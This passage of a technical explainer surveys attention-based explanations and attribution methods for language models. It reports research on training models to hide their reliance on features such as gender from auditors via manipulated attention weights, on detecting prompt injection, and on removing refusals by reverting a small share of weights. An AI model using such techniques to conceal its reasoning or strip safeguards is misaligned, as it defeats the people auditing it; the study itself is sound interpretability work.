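Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the low correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the trained model and replaced them with numbers the model might never produce. They had also searched separately for each text, which makes success almost inevitable. If a classifier reduces each word to a single number, and three words have the values 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The IMDb reviews had 179 tokens on average, so countless sets of weights would give the same result.

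Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, again on BiLSTMs. In one, they trained the model with equal weights on every word to see whether it did worse. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on sorting business news from world news. If a model doesn't need its learned weights, changing them can't show whether they explain a prediction, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two news tasks.

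They also trained the model eight times from different random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary when no one is deliberately searching for alternatives. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a lot between runs, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found less surprising. For single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset), the weights were quite stable.

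In a further test, they imposed fixed weights on a small network that processes each word on its own. If the BiLSTM's weights pick out useful words, they should help the small network too. The F1 scores were as follows:

| Weights imposed on the small network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
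| From the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the weights aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence about which words the BiLSTM relied on. The weights could point to words that are useful for the task in general, whether or not this BiLSTM used them.

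The last row comes from their fourth test. Instead of searching text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where *ŷ* stands for predictions, *α* for attention weights, *a* for the new model and *b* for the original. TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, KL measures how far apart the weights are, and *λ* sets how much the difference in weights counts. On IMDb, the new model's F1 score was 0.906, about the same as the original's, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 between the weights.

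A real model can make nearly the same predictions with very different weights. But for a given change in the predictions, the weights could not change nearly as much as in the text-by-text search, and the new weights were poor guides for the small network in every task except anaemia. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for inference between sentences. This failure doesn't prove that no such weights exist, but it suggests that two-class problems like the earlier ones are unusually easy to manipulate.

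Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible account of a prediction, other accounts can exist too, and human judges have to decide how convincing each one is. Jain and Wallace's demand is reasonable for a faithful account, because if a model can make the same predictions with very different attention weights, the weights don't fully reveal how it gets from input to output. The owner of the coding assistant needs a faithful account to find the right repair.

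### Training a model to hide what it uses

These experiments looked for misleading weights in order to test a theory. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could produce them on purpose. They chose a set of words that the model should appear to ignore, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty during training:

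$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

Here *m* is the total attention weight on the chosen words. With *λ* = 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the weight is on them and 0.01 when 1% of it is. For models with many heads, the penalty applied either to the average over the heads or to the head with the most weight on the chosen words, in case an auditor checked the heads one by one.

One task was to tell from a biography whether its subject was a man or a woman. Pruthi and colleagues had taken the correct answers from the pronouns, and BERT was right only 72.8% of the time when the pronouns were hidden. When they were visible, it was right every time and gave them 80.8% of its attention weight on average. After training with the penalty, their share was below 0.001%, but BERT was still right 99.9% of the time, which it could not have managed without using the pronouns. The method worked less well on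 film reviews, where two smaller models lost much of their accuracy when they had to judge the tone of the reviews while giving them little attention weight.

The models used information from the pronouns in two ways despite giving them little attention. A BiLSTM can copy a pronoun's information into the vectors of neighbouring words before attention is applied. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler model that couldn't mix information between words made the pronouns' vectors much longer instead, so that even a tiny weight had a large effect. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector should reveal the second method but would miss the first.

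Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies from models that classified people as surgeons or physicians. All the models used gender to reach about 96% accuracy. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention weights, and none when they showed the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. The study was very small, but the result is unsurprising because the manipulated highlights no longer included any sign of gender.

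### A large weight can work against the output

Even an honest weight leaves out whether a word made the output more likely or less likely. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a transformer with a single layer, which is simple enough to show why. It classifies a text as positive when its score is above zero. If we write out the definitions of the score and of each head's output together, we get

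$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(i)}\,\bigl(W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)}\bigr)$$

where *K* is the number of heads, *α* is the weight that a head gives to token *t*, *v* is the token's value vector, and *W* turns that vector into a single number. Attention weights are never negative, so the direction of a token's contribution depends entirely on the part in brackets, which an attention map doesn't show. Suppose a model has one head and two tokens, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the numbers in brackets are −1 and 3. The contributions are −0.6 and 1.2, and the score is 0.6. The model calls the text positive, although the token with the larger weight pushed the other way.

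Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. Their test takes the item with the largest score in an explanation, removes it and computes

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

which is the model's confidence in its original prediction with item *x*\* present, minus its confidence without it. If the explanation gave the item a positive score but confidence rises when it is gone, the test counts a violation. In one restaurant review, the customer praised "good service" but also wrote "horrible garbage", and the model called the review negative. Raw attention gave both phrases positive weights, so it couldn't show that the first had counted against the verdict.

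For recurrent and convolutional models, the item with the largest attention weight violated the test 31% of the time. For two transformers that answer questions about images, it did so 45% of the time, hardly better than the 47% for random scores. Multiplying the attention weights by the length of the value vectors only reduced the transformers' rate to 42%, because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative. Multiplying the attention weights by their gradients in every layer reduced it to 21%.

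In the same two transformers, though, removing the items with the most attention lowered the model's confidence by 0.136 on average, compared with 0.028 for random items. The items with the most raw attention therefore mattered more than most, even though the top item was nearly as likely to oppose the prediction as a random one. Standard tests of explanations can miss this problem because they usually remove many items at once. Liu and colleagues found that the second-ranked item often did support the prediction, so removing it together with the first hides the first item's failure.

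The study removed items in three ways and averaged the results, because a model may react oddly to an input with a gap in it. The exact rates still depend on those choices and may differ in today's text models. But softmax weights are never negative, so any explanation that uses only those weights will also lack a sign.

For the coding assistant, this could reverse the meaning of the evidence. A large weight on the warning might mean that the warning made the deletion less likely but something else in the input outweighed it.

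### What later work on transformers adds

Lopardo and colleagues compared attention weights with methods that use gradients or alter the text and record what the model does. In a sentiment example, all the methods marked "questionable" as important, but only the attention weights ranked "popular" highest. Lopardo and colleagues concluded that the other methods can capture more useful information than attention weights alone, though they didn't claim that those methods are reliable in general. Their proofs apply to one layer.

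Wen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets. One layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while the model remained highly accurate, because training can reach very different solutions to the same problem. Someone who inspected only that layer could easily have misunderstood how the model worked.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are mistaken. They propose a way to extract "efficient attention", the part of the attention weights that affects the output. In language tasks that require context, they found that efficient attention provided minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the model's output. If this holds up in larger models, it would support explaining outputs with these processed weights, not with the raw weights that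 most heat maps show.

The strongest recent result in favour of attention comes from a machine translation study by Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation via Attention-Guided Knowledge Distillation* (2026). They used eight methods to compute attribution maps for a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs with the maps inserted into its attention calculation, reasoning that a better map should help the student more.

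The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a reference translation. Each map was multiplied into the student's attention scores, either in the encoder, which reads the German sentence, or in cross-attention, through which the English output draws on the German.

| Map | BLEU, map in encoder | BLEU, map in cross-attention |
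|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 25.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 | 28.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 28.5 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 | 26.1 |

In the encoder, attention weights and value zeroing clearly outperformed gradient-based methods. Results were similar for French and Arabic. Random maps made translations slightly worse, so the good maps must have contained useful information.

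However, the size of the gains is misleading. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the source sentence and its correct translation, and gave it to the student during testing as well as training, so the map could reveal something about the answer. They describe this as an idealised setting for comparing methods. The methods ranked similarly when they used the teacher's own translations instead of human ones, but the maps still came from the text the student had to produce.

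The design may also favour maps that resemble attention. The student receives each map through its attention scores, so a map from another model's attention is already in a suitable form. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found related evidence by training a separate transformer to reproduce the maps. The more often it identified a map's three highest-scoring source tokens, the more that map had helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. They suggest that maps are useful when a transformer can easily generate similar ones. But a map that is easy to imitate can still misrepresent what the teacher relied on.

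Two other choices probably put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged attention weights over all layers but took most gradient scores from the first layer only. Input × gradient and layer gradient × activation are the same calculation at different layers, and using the encoder's last layer instead of the first raised the score from 33.7 to 37.7. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also reduced each token's gradients to a length, which discards the sign, one of the main advantages of gradients in Liu and colleagues' test.

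The cross-attention results are another reason for caution, because there the order is reversed and two gradient methods rank higher. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that maps used there mislead the student once its translation differs from the one used to compute them. Whatever the cause, a ranking that depends on where the map is used can't purely measure how well each method describes the teacher. The study shows that attention weights contain a lot of information about which source words correspond to which words in the translation, but not that they are the most faithful account of the teacher's computation.

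### When weights are usable evidence

A large weight on the warning would give the coding assistant's owner a good reason to test whether the warning affected the output, for example by deleting it and running the assistant again. Before such a test, the weight is stronger evidence if it comes from an early layer, where each vector still mostly represents its own token. In later layers, the vector at the warning's last word may summarize everything up to that point. The weight is also stronger evidence if the head's attention pattern affects the output, which the owner can check by replacing the head's weights with equal ones.

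Weights are more useful when combined with other measurements. Gradients improved them in experiments by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues, and the coefficients that Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned for each head turned them into fairly good estimates of reliance. Weights alone can't show whether the warning encouraged or discouraged the deletion, or which of two segments mattered more when their shares are close.

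A small attention weight is much weaker evidence that a model ignored a token than a large weight is that the model used it. The token's content may have reached the output through another token, or its value vector may be long enough to offset the small weight. A company that wants its hiring model to look fair could make it use gender in either way, so an auditor shouldn't accept low attention to gender as proof that the model ignores it.

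The exception is a segment that receives a weight of exactly zero from every later token, in every head and every layer. In a transformer that moves information between positions only through attention weights, that segment's content cannot reach the output. This happens only when the model leaves the segment out of the attention calculation, as in sparse attention.

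## Computing an attribution map

Unlike attention weights, the scores in many attribution maps can be negative. For example, the coding assistant's warning should have a negative score if it made the deletion less likely. Before choosing a method, the owner has to decide which output to explain, how to divide up the input, and what to compare the input with.

### Which output to explain

The output has to become a single number. For one token, this is usually its logit or log-probability. For a sentence or a tool call, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the probability of the chosen tokens given everything before them:

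$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

where *C* is the context, *Q* is the question and *r* stands for the tokens of the response. The logarithm of this probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so long statements get lower totals than short ones. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide by the number of tokens to make statements comparable.

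A tool call involves several decisions, such as which tool to use and which path to give it, and the owner can compute a separate attribution map for each. To find out why the assistant deleted a folder instead of a file, the owner can map the difference between the logits for delete_folder and delete_file at the first token where the names differ. A request to "delete the old data" probably raises both logits, so most of its effect cancels out in the difference.

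The resulting map shows which parts of the input influenced the output, not which parts support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the first contributive attribution and the second corroborative attribution. If a model misreads a table and states the wrong figure, nothing in the input supports the statement, but a contributive method should still give the table a high score.

### What to score and what to compare it with

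The pieces of input can be tokens, sentences, files or whole tool results. Smaller pieces locate influence more precisely but usually need more computation, and removing one can change the meaning of the text around it. For example, deleting "not" from "do not delete this folder" reverses the instruction. Sentences are a common compromise, and ContextCite mostly uses them.

Every method also compares the real input with some alternative, often called a baseline. ContextCite deletes the text. Other methods replace it with neutral tokens, stop the model from attending to it, or have another model write a plausible substitute. The choice matters because deleting the chemist's data sheet tests whether the answer depends on the sheet, while changing 78 to 87 tests whether the answer changes with the figure. Deletion also shortens the input and can leave text unlike the model's training data, which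 may change the output for reasons unrelated to the deleted content.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

If *F*(*x*) is the output, multiplying each number in the input by its gradient gives a simple score:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a language model, the *x*<sub>i</sub> are the coordinates of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. Adding up a token's coordinate scores gives one signed score for the token. The method needs only one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together.

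The gradient can be 0 for an input that has already had its full effect on the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable function equivalent to *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1). At *x* = 2, the output is 1 and a slight change in *x* doesn't affect it, so the gradient is 0, even though lowering *x* to 0 would lower the output to 0.

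Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *x*′ to the real input *x*:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

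When the integral is exact, the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, so the investigator can check the calculation by adding up the scores. If the total isn't close to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), the investigator needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough.

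"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks," which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier or zero vectors for text. A zero vector doesn't correspond to any word, and neither do most of the points between it and a real embedding, so the method averages the model's gradients mostly over inputs that no text could produce.

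### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output's score and divides it among the parts of the network that produced it, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. The total, called relevance, is meant to stay the same from layer to layer. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

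Here *W*<sub>ij</sub> is the connection from input *i* to output *j*, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2.

Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the parts of a transformer that the linear rule doesn't cover:

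- When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, each receives half the relevance of the product. The same rule applies to queries and keys.
- At the softmax, a linear approximation gives score *i* a relevance of $x_i(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j)$, where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the score and *s*<sub>i</sub> the resulting attention weight. Some relevance goes to a constant term instead of any score.
- An activation function with one input and one output passes all its relevance back unchanged.
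- Normalisation layers also pass relevance back unchanged, as if the number they divide by were fixed.

The calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass. A good map should identify the words whose removal changes the output most. In a test of this on next-word prediction with Llama 2-7B, AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05 and input × gradient 0.18.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to show that, under the equal split, the relevance of each number depends on which pair the network multiplies first. The table also includes integrated gradients and leave-one-out, which sets one number to zero and records how much the output falls.

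| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Relevance, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated gradients from 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

LRP can give different maps for two networks that always produce the same output. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all the relevance through the values. In BERT models trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, its scores correlated with leave-one-out scores at 0.52, versus 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On full IMDb reviews, the two LRP methods were about equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

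However, CP-LRP gives words no credit for their effect on attention weights. In the chemist's question, the words "boiling point" might direct a head to the right figure without contributing anything to the vector the head copies, and CP-LRP would miss that part of their influence.

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) present UNPACK, a method that uses numbers recorded during one forward pass instead of gradients. At each head, it divides credit among token positions and then among the earlier parts of the model that made the head select those positions. They tested it on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Alice". UNPACK gave the correct name the highest score in 97 of 100 prompts. The tests used only this task, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, so it's unclear how well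 the method would work on a long agent transcript.

### Leave-one-out and the problem of copies

Leave-one-out measures reliance most directly. It makes the same subtraction as Liu and colleagues' violation test, but for every piece *i* of the input:

$$LOO_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where the last term is the score without that piece. An input of 200 sentences needs 201 forward passes. *AttriBoT* (2024) lowers the cost by using a smaller model as a stand-in, scoring large sections before their sentences, and discarding unpromising pieces early. *AttriBoT* also reports that the maps become less faithful as the stand-in gets smaller.

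Leave-one-out can fail badly when the input contains the same information more than once. Suppose two documents each state the answer to a question. The model gives the answer a probability of 0.9 with either document or both, and 0.1 with neither. Removing one document leaves the probability at 0.9, so each document scores 0, although together they raise the probability by 0.8.

Such copies are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined questions about documents with both text and images, with 15 candidate pieces of evidence for each question. In 102 of 196 questions, two or more candidates supported the same fact. An agent's input may contain even more repetition, because the agent often restates what its tools return.

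Shapley values, which come from the theory of dividing gains among people who cooperate, handle copies better. They add the documents one at a time, record how much each raises the probability, and average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

Here *n* is the number of documents, *π* is an order, *P* is the set of documents that come before *i* in that order, and *v* is the probability with a given set of documents. Two documents can be ordered in two ways. In each order, the first document raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. Each document's score is its average over the two orders, 0.4, and the scores add up to 0.8.

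A Shapley value of 0.4 doesn't reveal what would happen if someone deleted the document, though:

| Situation | Probability with neither, one or both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either document is enough | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The model needs both | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Computing both scores tells these situations apart. With only two pieces of evidence, it's simpler to report all four probabilities.

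The value also depends on which other documents are present. A third copy would lower each score to about 0.27. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) considers this dependence an advantage when dividing credit among the documents behind a summary, because the only source of an answer receives more. For an investigator, a low score could mean that a document is unimportant or that it is one of many copies of a crucial one.

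Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide credit differently even in simple cases. For the function min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to *x*<sub>1</sub>, the smaller input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

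Both methods are complete, and both are linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to small changes to its input. A map can therefore be wrong even when its scores add up correctly.

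An exact Shapley calculation needs the probability for every subset of the documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley values to retrieved documents. The exact calculation is feasible there because a model often receives only a few documents. Six documents have 64 subsets, but 20 have more than a million, so investigators have to sample orders at random for longer inputs.

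### ContextCite: fitting a simple model

ContextCite also removes several pieces at once, but it uses the results to fit a simple model of how the language model responds. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the context into *d* pieces, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, with every subset equally likely, so that on average half the pieces remain. Record the subset as a vector *v* of ones and zeros.
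3. Run the language model on that subset and record the probability *p*(*v*) of its original response.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 32 times.
5. Find the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{p(v_k)}{1-p(v_k)} - b - w \cdot v_k\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

The weights are the attribution scores. Taking the logarithm of the fraction turns a probability, which lies between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which a linear model can fit more easily. The last term penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, a technique called LASSO. LASSO lets ContextCite score more sentences than it has runs, if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 runs to explain a response about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

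Across three tasks and two small open-weight models, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed leave-one-out, averaged attention weights and gradients. It also gave the injected text the highest score in more than 95% of successful prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. This makes it promising for investigating why an agent behaved strangely after opening a web page.

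ContextCite handles a few copies but not many. If we skip the logarithm and the penalty and use every subset, each of the two documents in the example scores 0.4, the same as its Shapley value. With five copies, each would score only 0.05, compared with a Shapley value of 0.16, because a random half of the context nearly always contains another copy. The penalty could then remove all five from the map.

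A linear model also can't represent interactions between documents. If the language model needs two documents together, ContextCite gives each some credit, and the map looks as though either would have helped alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check for such problems by testing whether the scores predict the response's probability for subsets of documents not used in the fit.

### Why generated text needs more than one map

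Most of these methods hold the model's earlier text fixed while explaining a later part. Suppose an agent reads the boiling point in the chemist's data sheet, writes "the sheet gives 78 °C", and then answers 78 °C. If we delete the sheet but keep that sentence, the model can still copy the figure from its own text. The map would show almost no influence from the sheet, even though the figure came from there.

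One solution is to delete the sheet and have the agent start again. This covers every route by which the sheet could affect the answer, but it doesn't show which route mattered, and the new run may differ for many reasons. Another solution is to compute a map for each step and connect them. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that reason about images, using a table of how much each token contributes to every later one.

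CAGE, a method from Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, works with almost any of the methods above. For each generated sentence, it scores all the prompt's sentences and all the earlier generated ones. It changes negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If *A* is the resulting table, with one row per sentence, the total influence along all routes is

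$$Y = A(I-A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* contains the direct influences, *A*² those that pass through one generated sentence, and so on. The calculation resembles attention rollout, except that it connects steps of the text instead of layers of the model.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The model's first generated sentence gets 0.7 of its influence from prompt sentence 1 and 0.3 from prompt sentence 2. The model's answer gets 0.1 from each prompt sentence and 0.8 from the generated sentence. A map that counts only direct influence on the answer would rate the two prompt sentences equally. CAGE also counts influence through the generated sentence, so it gives prompt sentence 1 a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 and prompt sentence 2 a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34.

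Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct maps on two datasets, one of questions that require several steps and one in which the model has to repeat facts from a list. They used two models, five underlying methods and two measures of faithfulness. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average gain of 11%. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on maths problems, with an average gain of 16%.

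The 80 wins are not fully independent, because the comparisons reuse the same examples and related measures. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185, where lower is better. Still, such a consistent advantage is good evidence that direct maps miss influence that passes through generated text. The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a separate test of whether the map spreads credit evenly over the relevant sentences of a maths problem.

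CAGE has two limitations that matter for the coding assistant. It discards negative scores, so it can't show that the warning discouraged the deletion. It also assigns all of a sentence's influence to earlier text, so if a model answered entirely from memory, the map would still divide full credit among the earlier sentences. Walker and Ewetz found that relaxing either rule made the maps much less faithful, so these problems aren't easy to fix.

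AttriCoT, a method from Wei and colleagues, removes one sentence of the input or the reasoning at a time and measures the change in the log-probability of every later sentence. It keeps the negative scores. Each removal takes one forward pass, so 50 input sentences and 30 generated ones need about 80 passes. AttriCoT doesn't add up indirect effects, where one sentence influences another through a third, but an investigator can trace them through the table of scores.

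For long conversations, *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back recursively, one turn at a time. When the trace reaches a tool result, it continues to the tool call that produced it and then to the sources of that call's arguments. In one example, an airline's agent promised a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A direct map pointed to a message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. The trace found the customer's health reason and the lookup that had returned the insurance details. Across four open-weight models, direct maps found 11–38% of the original sources, while recursive tracing found 82–94%.

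Tang and colleagues also used open-weight models to trace conversations that GPT-4.1 had produced, because they had no access to its internals. Such a trace shows where the information appears in the conversation and how a different model connects it, but it doesn't establish what GPT-4.1 relied on.

### Learning which components matter

The methods so far calculate or estimate scores for one output. Matryoshka Attribution instead learns, over a whole dataset, which internal parts of a model matter for a task. Arora and colleagues start with a score of zero for every component, such as an attention head or a feed-forward block. They then repeat these steps:

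1. Choose a random number *k* of components to keep, and a pair of inputs with different correct answers, such as the same sentence with different names.
2. Turn the scores *S* into a soft mask, σ(*S* + *c*), where σ squeezes each value to between 0 and 1 and the constant *c* makes the values add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on one input, but blend each component's activation with its activation on the other input. The lower a component's mask value, the more of the other activation it receives.
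4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

Because *k* keeps changing during training, the learned scores rank the components by importance in an order that works for a set of any size, and each larger set contains the smaller ones. On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, Matryoshka scored 5.6, and the next best entry scored 1.95.

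That lead is so large partly because the benchmark's measure has no upper limit and favours large sets of components. Arora and colleagues point this out and add a measure that rewards small sets. On that measure, Matryoshka scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the type of component.

They also used the method to compare the base Llama 3.1 8B model with the version trained to follow instructions. Restoring the highest-scoring 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed most of the model's refusals of harmful requests. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, at 69.5% compared with 69.1%.

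The coding assistant's owner could use Matryoshka to find which heads usually matter when the model chooses between tools, and therefore which attention weights to examine. It wouldn't show whether the warning influenced this particular deletion. Arora and colleagues suggest training another model to predict scores for individual examples, but they haven't built one.

### Cost and access

A backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass and much more memory. Methods that use only forward passes can therefore be practical for long inputs even when they need more runs.

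| Method | Computation for *n* pieces of input | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | One forward and one backward pass | Model weights |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Model weights |
| AttnLRP | About one forward and one backward pass, plus one more forward pass to save memory | Model weights and a rule for every type of layer |
| Leave-one-out | *n* + 1 forward passes | Output probabilities |
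| Exact Shapley values | 2<sup>*n*</sup> forward passes | Output probabilities |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes | Output probabilities |
| CAGE | The underlying method, repeated for each generated sentence | Same as the underlying method |
| AttriCoT | About one forward pass per input or generated sentence | Output probabilities |
| Matryoshka | Thousands of training steps per task | Model weights |

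With an open-weight model, the owner could start with leave-one-out on whole segments, then use ContextCite on the sentences in the segments that matter. If the input repeats the same instruction in several places, the owner should also remove all the copies together, because deleting one copy at a time would not reveal their effect.

If a closed model returns only text, the owner has to run the assistant repeatedly and count how often it chooses delete_folder. Estimating a probability near 0.5 to within 0.1 takes about 100 runs, so leave-one-out on 50 sentences would take about 5,100 runs. Comparing three or four whole segments is much more realistic.

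## Testing whether an attribution map is right

Suppose the coding assistant's owner computes a map that gives the warning a score near zero. Before concluding that the assistant ignored the warning, the owner needs to know whether the map is faithful. The owner can't compare the map with a correct answer, because nobody knows in advance which words a large model relied on. The available tests check for properties any faithful map must have, such as changing when the model changes or predicting the effect of deleting a sentence. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, since a method that fails it isn't worth testing further.

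### Scrambling the model's weights

A map that explains a model should depend on what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by comparing a trained model's map with the map they got after replacing the model's weights with random numbers. In one version, they randomised the layers in order from the output back to the input to see how the map changed at each step. In a related test, they trained a second model on data with shuffled labels. That model could only memorise its training examples, so its maps should also differ from those of the model trained on the correct labels.

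They ran these tests on image classifiers. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each step on the way back to the input, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Someone who saw the outline of a bird in such a map could easily have taken it as evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

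With integrated gradients and input × gradient, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. This happened because both methods multiply by the input. For example, if the input is (0, 2, 0, 3) and the trained model's gradients are (1, 0.5, −2, 1), the scores are (0, 1, 0, 3). If the scrambled model's gradients are (−1, −1, 3, 0.4), the scores are (0, −2, 0, 1.2). The same positions have nonzero scores in both maps, and a plot of only the sizes of the scores hides the change of sign.

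*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) accepts that a map should change with the model but argues that a bigger change isn't necessarily better. The randomization test often uses a similarity index that depends on how much two maps vary together. Two maps of pure noise don't vary together at all, so a method that ignored the model and returned new random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so the test unfairly favors them.

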